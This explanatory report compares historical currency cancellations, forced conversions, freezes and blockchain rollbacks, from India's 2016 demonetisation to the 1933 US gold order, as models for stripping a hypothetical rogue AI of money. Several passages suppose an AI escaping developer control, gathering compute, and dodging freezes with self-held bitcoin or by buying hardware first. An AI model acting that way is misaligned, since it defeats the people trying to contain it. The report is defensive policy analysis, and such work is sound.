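# Historical asset repudiation as a model for stripping a rogue AI of resources

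## What is asset repudiation, and why consider it against a rogue AI?

Asset repudiation is a coordinated refusal to honour someone's claim to an asset. The refusal can come from those who issue, hold, record or accept the asset. Governments have refused their own banknotes, as India did with its two largest denominations in 2016, and have blocked other governments' reserves, as Western states did with Russia's in 2022. Companies that issue digital dollars block individual holders, and the people who run a blockchain have occasionally rewritten its records to undo a theft. In each case the holder's wealth consisted of promises and records, which lose their value when the people responsible for them stop honouring them.

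A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the intentions of its developers and operators. It might one day hold wealth of this kind and use it to keep itself running. Banks, issuers and sellers could try to strip it of that wealth, perhaps without finding the machines it runs on. How well this might work depends first on the type of asset it holds.

### Claims and things

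A bank deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer, and a bond is a debt owed by the company or government that sold it. British banknotes still carry a written promise to pay. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England primer (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), points out that if everyone in an economy pooled all their assets and debts, every financial asset would cancel against somebody's debt, leaving only things such as land, houses, machinery and gold.

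A computer, like other machinery, works whether or not anyone agrees that its user owns it. A diesel generator will produce electricity for a thief, and a skill such as programming stays with whoever has it. Taking the computer or cutting off the generator's fuel requires physical access, whereas a bank can make a balance useless by changing an entry.

Some assets are hard to classify as either claims or things. A company that has paid a year ahead for servers in someone else's data centre has bought a claim on the provider, who can still switch the servers off. Bitcoin is even harder to classify. It has no debtor, and McLeay and colleagues thought digital currencies were closer to commodities such as gold than to money. But unlike gold, which can be made into jewellery, a bitcoin is useful only if other people are willing to record it and buy it.

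People accept a claim such as a banknote because they expect to be able to pass it on. The Bank of England has not exchanged its notes for gold since 1931; it repays a note only with other notes. In *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which acts as a bank for central banks, describes deposits in the same way: each seller accepts a deposit because they expect the next seller to accept it. The BIS adds that this can also work in reverse, so that acceptance collapses suddenly when sellers expect others to refuse.

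The law only partly determines which money people accept. McLeay and colleagues explain that legal-tender status has a narrow meaning to do with repaying debts, and that in an ordinary sale the two parties can agree on any means of payment. In some prisoner-of-war camps they used cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted. A seller may therefore refuse valid money, and people may keep trading money that a state has disowned. Private firms can also organise a refusal. According to the BIS, the Suffolk Bank of Boston, which cleared banknotes for New England from 1825 to 1858, stamped the notes of failed banks in red ink to stop them circulating.

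### Who can refuse a payment

Suppose a small firm owes $20,000 to a supplier that rents out servers, and the two use different banks. The firm sends its bank a payment order. The bank checks the order and lowers the firm's balance. The central bank, where both banks hold accounts, then moves $20,000 from the first bank's account to the second's. The second bank raises the supplier's balance, and the supplier switches on the servers. *Let's speak the same language* (Van Hee, Kosse and colleagues, 2025) diagrams this route and its main variants, so a reader can count the parties that could refuse.

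The issuer is the body whose promise or decree gives the asset its value. Here that is the firm's own bank, since the deposit is that bank's debt, backed by the central bank, which issues the money that banks pay each other. The custodian holds the asset for the owner. Here that is the same bank, though for shares it would more likely be a broker or a securities depository. Ledger-keepers, here both banks and the central bank, write the entries. A payment carrier passes the order along. Between two domestic banks the carrier is the interbank payment system, for a card purchase it is a card network, and for a payment abroad it is often a correspondent bank, which keeps accounts for other banks. Finally, the seller can decline the money or the customer.

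How many parties could refuse a payment depends on how it is made. If both firms used the same bank, that bank would settle the payment on its own books and nobody else would need to act. A cash payment involves no intermediary.

A carrier can also refuse in two ways, by blocking or by rejecting. According to the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, a shipping company that must "block" a parcel keeps it, while one that "rejects" a parcel sends it back. Likewise, a payer whose payment is rejected still has the money and can try somewhere else.

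### Blockchains and stablecoins

A blockchain is a ledger stored as identical copies on many computers. Anyone can read a public blockchain and, in principle, help maintain it. The operators who maintain it, called validators, group new transactions into blocks and follow a fixed procedure to agree on which block comes next. Bitcoin's validators compete using computing power. On Ethereum, another large public chain, validators put up their own coins and can lose some for misconduct. Tron relies on a small group of validators chosen by vote, so an authority that wants a transaction refused has far fewer people to persuade.

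Coins on a blockchain sit at an address, which works roughly like an account number. To move them, someone must sign an order with the address's private key, a long secret number. The validators check the signature but cannot check who made it. Many holders leave their keys with an exchange, which acts as a custodian and can refuse their orders just as a bank can, but holders who keep their own keys have no custodian who could refuse them. Because the key is only a number, a computer program can keep one as well as a person can.

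A stablecoin is a blockchain token whose issuer aims to hold it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and usually does so by keeping reserves such as bank deposits and short-term government debt. The BIS put the total in circulation at about $320 billion at the end of May 2026, most of it in two dollar coins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. That is small compared with the trillions of dollars in bank deposits. Stablecoins matter for repudiation because they have issuers, which the designers of the underlying system had wanted to do without. Issuers control the balances of their coins and have in many cases frozen the coins at particular addresses, regardless of who held the keys.

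| Party | Bank transfer | Stablecoin transfer | Bitcoin transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The payer's bank, with the central bank behind it | The stablecoin company | None |
| Custodian | The payer's bank | An exchange, or nobody if the holder keeps the key | An exchange, or nobody if the holder keeps the key |
| Ledger-keeper | Both banks and the central bank | Validators | Validators |
| Payment carrier | The interbank payment system | The blockchain's own network | The blockchain's own network |
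| Seller | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier |

American law is starting to require issuers to use this ability. The GENIUS Act, which the U.S. Congress passed as *119th Congress Public Law 27* in 2025, provides for court and agency orders that require a company to seize, freeze or destroy stablecoins it has issued, or to prevent their transfer. The act will take effect by 18 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports that two Treasury agencies have also proposed a rule requiring issuers to be able to block transfers between people who are not their customers. The rule would cover most payments between strangers.

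### Four ways to repudiate an asset

An issuer can cancel an asset it has issued. When a state does this to notes or coins by withdrawing their legal-tender status, it is called demonetisation. How much holders lose depends almost entirely on the terms of exchange. The Bank of England withdrew one of its £50 notes in April 2014 but promised to exchange it for a newer one at any time, so nobody lost anything. A short deadline and an identification requirement would make the same withdrawal much harsher.

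A state can also order a forced conversion, in which holders must exchange one currency or asset for another at a rate and within limits the state sets. Holders have to come forward to make the exchange, and they lose any amount above the limit, or their whole holding if they are unwilling to be identified.

A freeze blocks the use or transfer of an asset while its title stays with the owner. OFAC says blocked property is frozen and "not seized", though the owner may not withdraw it, transfer it or deal in it without permission. Confiscation transfers the title itself without the owner's consent. Both immediately stop the holder from spending the money, but an authority can lift a freeze and restore a wrongly accused owner's access, whereas confiscated money already belongs to someone else.

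The remaining method is to rewrite the ledger. In a rollback, validators replace a stretch of recorded blockchain history so that its transactions no longer count. They may instead adopt a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that older software rejects. If some operators refuse to go along, the chain can split in two, with the disputed coins still valid on one side. Those operators are holdouts, a term for any state, firm or validator that keeps honouring an asset others have repudiated.

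These methods differ in whom they affect. A freeze can single out one account. Cancellation and forced conversion affect everyone who holds that kind of money, and a rollback undoes everyone's transactions from a given period. These broader methods can be used against one hidden holder among millions without knowing which notes or coins belong to the target, but they also harm other holders and traders.

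### Money in the hands of a rogue AI

In this hypothetical scenario, an AI system is running on computers that its developers do not control, and it has money from trading, paid work or crime. It rents computing power to run more copies of itself, hires people for jobs it cannot do, and buys services such as data and software. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes measures to keep rogue AIs from spreading and gathering resources, such as strict identity checks at cloud computing providers, online financial services and platforms for hiring freelancers. The same paper warns that finding a rogue AI's hardware could be very difficult or effectively impossible. That is the best reason to look at its money, since a bank can freeze an account without knowing where the account holder is.

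A serious objection comes from *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which argues that economic sanctions, among other levers, may lose their effect once an AI can replicate and secure its own computing power or energy. Part of the argument is that threats may not deter an AI as they would a government. Repudiation can still work in that case, because it takes away money the AI could have spent, however the AI responds to threats. But the rest of the argument applies fully to repudiation, which would do little to stop an AI that no longer has to pay anyone for computing power or electricity.

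Containing a rogue AI requires stopping it from growing and operating, not just making it poorer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), one of several recent proposals for responding to such an emergency, sets a similar standard, under which the system may survive in a contained state but must lose its capacity to operate freely. The paper lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to survive: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. Money is not on the list, though a footnote allows that a rogue AI may control monetary assets. The omission is unsurprising because processors need electricity rather than money to run, but money matters when somebody else owns the processors and expects payment.

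### Measuring a refusal

Five measures can be used to compare a cancelled banknote with a frozen stablecoin, and an example with invented figures shows how they fit together. Suppose a rogue AI holds $10 million: $5 million in bank accounts, $3 million in a stablecoin and $2 million in bitcoin, for which only it has the keys. At 9 a.m. on Monday, investigators identify its accounts and addresses. The banks and the stablecoin company agree to freeze the money they control, and the last freeze is in place by 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

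Response time is the time from the event that calls for action until the asset can no longer be used. Here it is 54 hours. Someone else might count from when the AI first got out of control, perhaps weeks earlier, so a response time means little unless the starting event is stated.

Reach is the share of the target's holdings that the cooperating parties can affect. They can affect the deposits and the stablecoins but not the bitcoin, so reach is $8 million out of $10 million, or 80%.

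Escape is the share of those reachable holdings that the target moves or spends before the action takes effect. If the AI spends $2 million during the 54 hours, escape is 25%, and the freeze catches the remaining $6 million.

Re-entry is the share of the cancelled or frozen value that the holder later recovers through other people or through exemptions. Exemptions are a normal part of the machinery; OFAC issues general licences in most of its sanctions programmes for transactions it would otherwise prohibit. If $600,000 finds its way back to the AI, re-entry is 10%. The share of its wealth that the AI has lost for good is then

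reach × (1 − escape) × (1 − re-entry) = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54,

or $5.4 million. Had the banks and the stablecoin company acted instantly, the figure would have risen to $7.2 million. No gain in speed could have taken it past $8 million, because speed does nothing about the bitcoin.

Harm to bystanders, the fifth measure, does not fit the formula. Suppose the banks also freeze the accounts of 40 customers whose names resemble those on the target accounts, and these people cannot pay rent for three weeks. Such errors are common enough that OFAC has a standing procedure for releasing property blocked because of mistaken identity or a typing error. Whether $5.4 million justifies 40 missed rents is a matter of judgement, and the answer changes if 40 million people miss their rent.

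The AI in this example has lost more than half its money. It still has $2.6 million, plus whatever it bought between Monday and Wednesday. If it earns nothing more, the money will last 26 months at a running cost of $100,000 a month, but less than six weeks at $2 million a month.

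## What happens when a state cancels its own banknotes?

A central bank can cancel its own notes by decree, without persuading foreign banks or validators to join in. Several governments have done so hoping to ruin people who held large amounts of illegal cash. India's attempt in 2016 is the best documented. It took effect within hours and covered most of the country's currency, but the hoarders still got nearly all their money back.

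### India, 8 November 2016

At 8:15 p.m., Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in an unscheduled television address that India's 500-rupee and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes, worth about $7.50 and $15, made up 86% of the currency in circulation by value. Modi said he was targeting corruption, counterfeit notes and "black money", the Indian term for income hidden from the tax authorities.

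Very few officials knew beforehand. Lahiri's *The Great Indian Demonetization* (2020) reports that the board of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), met that same day to consider a finance ministry letter recommending the step. The ministry complained that the supply of the two notes had grown by 76% and 108% in five years, while the economy had grown by only about 30%.

To keep the plan secret, the government and the RBI did not print and distribute large stocks of new notes in advance, according to *Cash and the Economy* by Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, the most detailed study of the episode. Usable currency therefore fell by 75% overnight, and printing replacements took months.

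People could no longer spend most of their cash, but ordinary holders could deposit old notes at a bank until the end of December, and Indians living abroad had until the following June. Customers whose identity the bank had not properly verified could deposit at most 50,000 rupees, about $750. At first, each person could swap only 4,000 rupees a day directly for new notes, and depositors could withdraw only 20,000 rupees a week. The authorities also let people pay utility bills and buy train or airline tickets with the old notes, and they made exceptions for weddings. The RBI issued 21 press releases changing the rules in November alone, which left many people unsure what they could deposit or withdraw.

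### The forecast and the count

That November, Attorney General Mukul Rohatgi told a newspaper that the government expected 11 to 12 trillion rupees to return to the banks and 3 to 4 trillion to stay out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Black money pegged at Rs 4 lakh-crore*. He regarded the missing part as the black money. The central bank would no longer owe anything on notes that hoarders burned or abandoned.

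The notes came back much faster than that. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that people had returned 69% of them by the end of November and 87% by the middle of December. Rohatgi then told the Supreme Court that deposits had reached about 12 trillion rupees. The fact-checking site BOOM reported that this was already above the government's estimate. The revenue secretary, Hasmukh Adhia, said the government now expected every cancelled note to return. Analysts quoted in Oman Observer's *All pain, little gain* (2016) asked what purpose the exercise had served in that case.

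The RBI finished counting in 2018. According to Scroll.in's summary of its annual report, 15.31 trillion of the 15.42 trillion rupees in cancelled notes had been returned, or 99.3%. About 107 billion rupees never came back, roughly a thirtieth of what Rohatgi had predicted. Extra printing costs offset much of that gain. The broadcaster NDTV reported that the RBI spent 34.21 billion rupees on printing notes in 2015–16, 79.65 billion in 2016–17 and 49.12 billion in 2017–18. Over the last two years, that was about 60 billion rupees more than it would have spent at the 2015–16 level.

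### How the hoards got back in

A banknote carries no record of who owned it or how they earned it, so a bank clerk could not tell a tax evader's cancelled notes from a farmer's. Almost everyone in India held some of these notes honestly, so the government had to let almost everyone exchange them, and people with more cash than they could explain were able to exchange it through others. Prime Minister Modi more or less conceded this the following July, when he rebuked an audience of chartered accountants for helping suspicious companies recycle illegal cash, as the economist Ajit Ranade recalls in *Demonetisation At Ten And The Reckoning That Is Still Owed*.

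Limits per person did little to prevent this because, across the whole population, they added up to far more than the value of the cancelled notes. India had roughly 1.3 billion people, so the cancelled notes came to about 12,000 rupees per person, less than a quarter of what even a poorly documented customer could deposit.

In any exchange window with a limit per person, a hoarder can pay other people to exchange notes under their own unused allowances. The most that can be exchanged this way is the total unused allowance of everyone willing to help. A state can shrink that total by lowering the limit, but a lower limit also affects honest people whose savings exceed it.

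Nobody has directly measured how much the hoarders recovered, and the 99.3% figure includes everyone else's notes. If Rohatgi was right that hoarders held at least 3 trillion rupees, at least 96% of their cash returned to the banks, even if every missing note was theirs. But Rohatgi may well have overestimated the hoards. If hoarders held only 500 billion rupees, up to a fifth of their cash could have gone unreturned. Depositing cash was also sometimes risky, because it linked the money to a name. Ranade says some of the returned cash led to tax investigations.

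The cancellation also reached only wealth held in cash. Ranade cites a 2012 finance ministry white paper, which found that the cash officers seized in tax raids amounted to only about 4% to 7% of the hidden income people admitted to. The rest could sit in gold, overseas accounts, businesses, or property registered in someone else's name. If a hoarder held 7% of their wealth in the cancelled notes, spent none of it before midnight, and got 96% of it back into the banks, they lost about 0.3% of their wealth. Giving holders less than four hours to respond made almost no difference.

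### What it cost everyone else

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues measured the economic damage by comparing India's districts, of which there are about 600. New notes reached some districts much sooner than others. The researchers tracked this with daily records from about 4,000 currency chests, which are storerooms inside commercial banks that hold notes for the RBI. For each district they calculated

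currency ratio = (new notes received + small notes) ÷ (cancelled notes + small notes).

A ratio of 1 means that the district had as much usable currency as before. In December 2016 the median district's ratio was 0.42, and the ratios at the 90th and 10th percentiles differed by about 0.5. The researchers then estimated how closely changes in employment and other measures of activity followed this ratio.

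The comparison is fair only if the RBI did not direct new notes to places that were already doing well. It probably did not, because hardly anyone had been allowed to plan the distribution and the RBI did not know exactly where the old notes were. Districts that later ran short of cash had also followed the same trends as the others before November.

The study measured employment with a monthly household survey of about 110,000 adults, and economic activity with satellite readings of light at night, which pick up small unregistered businesses that official statistics miss. Employment fell by about 4% more in a district at the 10th percentile for currency than in one at the 90th, and night light fell by about 14% more. The study used an estimate from earlier research of how light relates to output to convert the 14% gap in light into a gap of about 4% in output. The employment result is less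 robust, because the gap shrinks to 2.6% and is no longer statistically significant when every district counts equally, regardless of how many people the survey reached there.

The researchers add up the district results and conclude that the cash shortage lowered national economic activity by at least 3% in November and December, and cut growth for the quarter by at least 2 percentage points. They call this a lower bound because a district short of cash also buys less from its neighbours, and a comparison between districts misses that loss. The effect faded over the next few months as new notes arrived. Lahiri also finds appreciable losses of jobs and output, and that the output losses were temporary.

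India's official GDP showed no clear break at the time, but the quarterly figures do not directly measure the informal economy, which employs about 81% of the country's workers.

Much of this harm fell on people who had nothing to hide. Ranade describes workers losing wages while they queued at banks and farmers who needed cash for labour and supplies. The new 2,000-rupee note was often hard to spend because people lacked change for it. A government with enough new notes ready could have spared people much of this. But preparing them would have meant letting many more people in on the secret, and a leak would have given hoarders time to act.

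### The government's defence

Demonetisation also had supporters, including many of the people standing in the queues. In November 2022 a later attorney general, R. Venkataramani, told the Supreme Court that the policy had achieved its objectives and that the judges should view it broadly. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Demonetisation #4 (Noon)* (2022), the judges strongly objected to using the outcome to justify how the government had made the decision. The court nevertheless upheld the policy in January 2023, with one judge dissenting.

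The wider case for cancelling the notes rests on tax compliance and digital payments. Lahiri and Ranade both point out that the government added goals like these after the original announcement. The benefits can still be real, but adding goals later makes it easier to find one that was achieved.

There is good evidence that cancelling the notes increased digital payments in the first months. Between October and December 2016, payments from electronic wallets doubled and card payments in shops rose sixfold. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that both grew faster in districts with less cash, which suggests that the shortage caused the shift. Ten years later, digital methods account for more than 98% of payments, according to Business Standard's *Ten years after demonetisation, puzzles persist between cash and clicks* (2026). It is far less clear how much of the decade's growth was due to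 the cancellation, since cheap smartphones and a new national system for instant payments arrived in the same years.

Indians also went back to holding cash. Business Today's *10 years after note ban, India’s cash holdings more than double* (2026) reported that their cash holdings had more than doubled to 42.55 trillion rupees by November 2026. A redesigned 500-rupee note now makes up about 86% of the value of all notes, the same share the two cancelled notes had in 2016.

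Lahiri judged from three years of evidence that the policy had limited success in achieving any of its stated objectives, including a wider tax base. Ranade is still asking how much extra tax the government collected.

The figures on counterfeits look better for the government. Banks detected about 760,000 fake notes in the year of the announcement and about 70% fewer in the year to March 2026, though the later count was still the highest in four years. The number of fakes detected is an imperfect guide to the number circulating.

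### Burma, the Soviet Union and Nigeria

On Saturday 5 September 1987, the government of Burma's military ruler, Ne Win, declared its 25, 35 and 75 kyat notes worthless and offered no exchange. The announcement came by radio, at 11 a.m. according to Global Voices' *Myanmar* (2009). Only notes of 1, 5 and 10 kyat remained valid. The cancelled notes made up 80% of the currency according to a chronology in the Los Angeles Times' *Year of Burmese Protests Culminated in Coup*, or two thirds according to a memoir by San San Tin, quoted by the blogger jpkoning (2014).

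Burma's government gave no reason for cancelling the notes. Two years earlier, it had cancelled three other notes to hurt black marketeers and broken a promise to exchange up to 5,000 kyat per person, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Commerce Snarled as Burma Rules Much of Its Currency Is Worthless*.

San San Tin describes some Burmese buying cancelled 75-kyat notes, first for 50 kyat each, then for 30 and then for 20, in the hope of a grace period that never came. The sellers could therefore turn cancelled notes into valid money even without an exchange window, though only for part of their value and at the buyers' expense. Most people recovered nothing. San San Tin writes that ordinary families lost their entire savings and that even beggars suffered.

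Bus and taxi drivers in Rangoon immediately refused the cancelled notes, and about 1,000 students stoned buses. The government closed universities and secondary schools. The protests were the first large ones in 13 years, and unrest grew through 1988 until the army seized power that September. Burmese people had many other grievances by then, including one-party rule and a stagnant economy, so the cancelled notes were at most one cause of the uprising.

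The Soviet government tried to exclude only the people it was targeting. On 22 January 1991, President Mikhail Gorbachev ordered all 50-rouble and 100-rouble notes withdrawn from midnight. They made up more than a third of the cash in circulation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Ruble Notes Withdrawn in War on Black Market*. Prime Minister Valentin Pavlov, who had assured parliament earlier that month that no such reform was coming, said the target was black-market traders' capital.

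People had three days to exchange their notes. Time reported that workers could exchange up to a month's salary, capped at 1,000 roubles, and pensioners up to 200 roubles. Anyone with more had to convince a commission that they had earned the money legally. The commission could include tax collectors and KGB officers. A separate order limited cash withdrawals from savings accounts to 500 roubles a month.

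Pavlov's government had expected to remove about 30 billion roubles. Estimates of the amount it removed range from 6 billion to 12 billion, and some of that may have been notes stranded abroad, which officials put at 7 billion. Wealthy traders found unofficial ways round the commissions, while elderly people crowded into the savings banks, and sailors, oil workers and others far from home had to plead for more time. The state then kept printing money, far more than it had withdrawn, and by autumn many city shops were empty. The reform further damaged trust in the government, but the Soviet Union broke up in December for much larger reasons.

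Nigeria gave its citizens far more warning. In October 2022 the central bank announced new designs for the 200, 500 and 1,000 naira notes, the three largest, and told people to hand in the old ones by the end of January. It argued that the change would help control inflation. The new notes appeared only in mid-December, and there were too few of them. Radio Univers' *Nigeria’s Supreme Court rules CBN naira redesign invalid* describes people sleeping outside banks because they could not get cash to buy food.

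The central bank moved the deadline to 10 February, but 16 state governments had gone to court. On 3 March the Supreme Court declared the policy invalid because the president had not consulted the states and the authorities had released too few new notes, according to DW's *Nigeria Supreme Court declares currency revamp invalid* (2023). It ordered that the old notes remain legal tender until the end of the year, so anyone who had kept a hoard of old naira could spend it again three weeks after the deadline. The court later ruled that the old notes would stay valid until the government replaces them, according to the trade publication Freight News.

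### Who can be let back in

| Case | Notice | Currency cancelled | Exchange offered | What happened to the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2016 | Under 4 hours | 86% | About seven weeks, with no ceiling on deposits by verified customers | 99.3% came back |
| Burma, 1987 | None | Two thirds to 80% | None | Holders lost them |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | A few hours | Over a third | Three days, up to 1,000 roubles without special proof | 6 to 12 billion roubles never came back |
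| Nigeria, 2022–23 | About three months | The three largest notes | Until 10 February 2023 | A court made them valid again |

None of these four governments could tell whose notes were whose, so the more generous the exchange they offered, the more money the target could exchange along with everyone else. Burma's refusal to exchange notes did make traders' stocks of 75-kyat notes worthless, but it did the same to everyone else's savings. The Soviet rules, which were stricter than a generous exchange but looser than Burma's, caught well under half of what the government wanted and frightened pensioners who had done nothing wrong.

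A state can avoid the harm of cancelling banknotes by letting all holders keep their money, including those it wanted to target. Ranade points out that when the European Central Bank decided in 2016 to stop issuing its €500 note, it left existing notes valid and exchangeable indefinitely.

Cancelling banknotes would be a poor way to strip a rogue AI of cash. An AI could hold cash only through people, and those people could exchange it at a bank, as the helpers of Indian tax evaders did. To stop them, a government would have to refuse exchange to people it had no other reason to suspect, or demand proof of honest earnings, which many innocent people, especially those paid in cash, could not provide.

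## What happens when a state forces everyone to convert their money?

India's tax evaders recovered their cash because they could deposit old notes in a bank account and keep the full amount. A forced conversion can prevent this because the state can replace the whole currency, including the money in bank accounts. The state can also cancel whatever exceeds each person's limit, or freeze it until the owner explains where it came from.

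Most of the evidence comes from Europe just after the Second World War. Governments had printed money to pay for the war, while rationing and price controls left people little to spend it on. Finance ministers feared that the unspent money would cause runaway inflation once controls ended. *The 1948 Currency Reform* (Tribe, 2001) summarises a survey of 24 European reforms between 1944 and 1952. Eight cut people's money outright, twelve blocked part of it in bank accounts, and four did both. The main aim was usually to fight inflation, but several governments also wanted to find people who had grown rich on the black market or by trading with the occupiers.

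Blocking money was gentler than writing it off. Dornbusch and Wolf (1991), in *Monetary Overhang and Reforms in the 1940s*, observe that most democracies blocked money, while almost none of the governments that wrote it off had been democratically elected. A government can release blocked money later if it finds it has taken too much. But people who expect to get their savings back spend more freely in the meantime, so the government has to block more than it would have needed to write off.

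### What a small saver and a hoarder keep

In June 1948, according to Tribe, the Soviet authorities in eastern Germany converted savings accounts on a sliding scale. The first 100 Reichsmarks (RM, the old German currency) converted at full value. The rate was then 5 to 1 up to 1,000 RM and 10 to 1 up to 5,000 RM. Officials investigated anything above that and could confiscate money earned from war profiteering or the black market.

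Suppose one person has 600 RM in savings and another has 100,000 RM, mostly from the black market. If each rate applies only to its own portion of the balance, they receive these amounts in new marks:

| Slice of the balance | Rate | Small saver | Hoarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 RM | 1 to 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 to 1,000 RM | 5 to 1 | 100 | 180 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 RM | 10 to 1 | – | 400 |
| Above 5,000 RM | Investigated | – | 0 |
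| Total | | 200 (33%) | 680 (0.7%) |

If the hoarder persuades the investigators to convert the last slice at 10 to 1, the total rises to 10,180 marks, or about 10%. The hoarder's loss therefore depends heavily on how good the investigators are.

How much a hoarder loses also depends on how much warning they have. A hoarder who had spread the money over 100 helpers' accounts beforehand, with 1,000 RM in each, would have received 280 marks from each account, or 28% of the original sum. A limit per person prevents this only if the hoarder has no time to recruit helpers, or if officials can trace the transfers afterwards. Officials are much more likely to trace bank transfers than cash.

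### Belgium, October 1944

Camille Gutt, finance minister of Belgium's wartime government in London, planned the currency conversion while the Germans still occupied the country. Martimucci and Fret's *Operation Gutt*, a history from the National Bank of Belgium's museum, reports that printing of the new notes began in London in March 1944.

The government returned in early September but could not get the notes shipped for another month, partly because the Allied command would not carry them on its warships. Meanwhile, the government sharply limited bank withdrawals. According to BNP Paribas' *Caricature depicting the monetary census ordered by the Belgian government*, Gutt said the limits were meant to prevent a run on the banks and did not disclose his larger plan.

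Many Belgians guessed it anyway and spent September buying diamonds, stamp collections, pianos, bicycles and railway season tickets. Some speculators stocked up on 20-franc and 50-franc notes, which turned out to be exempt.

Gutt announced the conversion on Friday 6 October, and it ran from the following Monday to Friday. Every household had to hand in all its notes of 100 francs or more. The head of the household presented a ration coupon and received up to 2,000 francs in new notes for each member, and the rest went into a blocked account. Martimucci and Fret give the example of a person living alone who brought in 50,000 francs and left with 2,000.

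Gutt froze bank deposits at the same time, so paying cash into an account beforehand did not help. Depositors could withdraw either 10% of their current balance or whatever they had held on 9 May 1940, the day before the German invasion. The second option protected prewar savings but not wartime gains. People also had to declare their securities, gold and foreign currency, and the government closed the exchange markets.

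Belgium's money supply fell from 165 billion to 57.5 billion francs in a few days, according to Moneyness' *Setelinleikkaus* (2024), a blog history of these reforms. Tribe gives a smaller fall, from 160.7 billion to 96.4 billion. Martimucci and Fret estimate that holders never handed in about 4% of the money in circulation. That is a larger share than in India, and in Belgium most of the money they did hand in stayed locked up.

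The government soon released some of the blocked money. Public bodies, churches and cultural associations could exchange without limit, which critics saw as an invitation to abuse. Firms could withdraw money to pay their workers, and at the end of October the government let each person convert another 3,000 francs. It promised to release 40% of the remaining blocked money as the economy recovered, and the National Bank of Belgium's *Gutt operation* dates that release to 1949. The other 60% became a compulsory loan to the state, which holders could use to pay special war taxes. The state repaid the loan in stages from the 1950s.

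The permanent losses came from those taxes. Martimucci and Fret put the rates at 70% to 95% of war profits and 100% of income from services provided directly to the enemy. The conversion kept the money in place and recorded who held it until parliament and the tax office could act.

This hurt ordinary people. Gutt proposed taxing any increase in wealth since May 1940, and taxpayers would have had to prove what they owned before then, but many small traders had kept no accounts. The government fell over the bill in February 1945, and its successors passed milder taxes that autumn.

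The conversion also failed to bring down prices. Moneyness reports that the retail price index rose from 260 in the month of the conversion to 387 the following September. Goods were still scarce, and the government had to supply francs to more than a million Allied soldiers. By the end of 1945 the money supply was back to about 80% of its level before the conversion.

Finland's reform shows how much Belgium gained by including deposits. On the last day of 1945, the Finnish government ordered people to cut banknotes of the three largest denominations in half. They could spend the left half for half the note's value, and the right half became a government bond due in 1949. But the reform did not cover bank accounts, and notes made up only 8% of the money supply, according to Moneyness. Banks had advertised deposits as a safe place for cash in the weeks beforehand.

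### West Germany, June 1948

The occupying armies imposed the conversion in western Germany. The Americans had the new Deutsche Marks (DM) printed in the United States and shipped to Bremerhaven in 23,000 unmarked steel crates, according to Sudrow's *Kleine Ereignisgeschichte der Währungsreform 1948* (2018). The crates were then stored in a bank cellar in Frankfurt. The military governments announced the conversion on Friday 18 June, and it took effect that Sunday.

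Each resident could exchange 60 RM in cash for 60 DM, receiving 40 at once and 20 later. Bank balances converted at 10 to 1, with half the proceeds blocked. In October the authorities cancelled 70% of the blocked half, released 20% and set aside 10% for investment. For every 100 RM in the bank, a saver therefore ended up with

5 + (0.30 × 5) = 6.50 DM.

The German conversion from Reichsmarks (RM) to Deutsche Marks (DM) treated large and small holdings much more alike than the Soviet scale did. Tribe explains that the authorities charged the 60 DM allowance against people's bank accounts at the 10 to 1 rate, so a saver with 600 RM in all kept 60 DM, or 10%. Someone with 100,000 RM kept about 6.5%. The main check on large holders was needing approval from the tax authorities to convert deposits above 5,000 RM.

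Wages, rents and prices carried over at 1 to 1. A pair of shoes that cost 20 RM on Saturday therefore started at 20 DM on Monday, while 20 RM in the bank had become 1.30 DM. A manufacturer's stock of shoes kept its value, as did houses, machines and shares in companies that owned such assets. Sudrow calls this a great social injustice, because the loss fell on savers and spared owners of real assets. A law to share the burden more evenly came only in 1952.

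Germans had expected a currency reform for years, and anyone who could exchange their money for something else did so. Dornbusch and Wolf report that in the last week before the reform, cigarettes rose from 5 to 50 RM on the black market and dollars traded for up to 1,000 RM. Firms had been hoarding goods for months, and when they put them on sale for the new currency, shop windows filled almost overnight.

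When people spend old money on goods, they pass the notes, and the coming loss, to the seller. A state can therefore collect nearly all the old money and still miss the people it was after. A black marketeer who bought a piano in time escaped the loss, leaving the seller to hand in the notes. An AI would escape in the same way if it turned its money into hardware before a freeze.

Germans accepted the new currency at once. Industrial output rose by more than half in five months, by Dornbusch and Wolf's figures, though some of the increase was probably production that firms had previously hidden. Tribe accepts that the economy needed a jolt but doubts that the exact terms of the conversion mattered much. But the recovery was hard on workers. Living costs rose by 17% in the second half of 1948, and on 12 November more than nine million people stopped work in protest, according to Sudrow.

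### The US gold order of 1933

On 5 April 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to exchange their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates for other money by 1 May, at $20.67 an ounce. *Gold Confiscation*, an account by the gold dealer U.S. Gold Bureau, says people could keep up to $100 in gold coin and certificates, along with collectors' coins. Anyone who kept more risked a $10,000 fine and ten years in prison.

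Americans handed over most of the gold they turned in before the order. *Why The U.S. Government Will Never Confiscate Gold Again*, by the metals consultancy CPM Group, estimates that they held 58 million ounces and turned in 40 million by the end of March. Trust in the banks had recovered after Roosevelt took office, and the Federal Reserve had asked banks for the names of people who had recently withdrawn gold. Americans turned in only another 4 million ounces by the May deadline.

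That would leave 14 million ounces, worth about $289 million at the official price. Econlib quotes a footnote by the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz about a nearly identical sum, $287 million in coin, which the Federal Reserve had removed from its estimate of the country's gold. They concluded that private holders had illegally kept most of it. If both estimates are right, the government failed to collect up to a quarter of the gold, despite threatening holders with prison.

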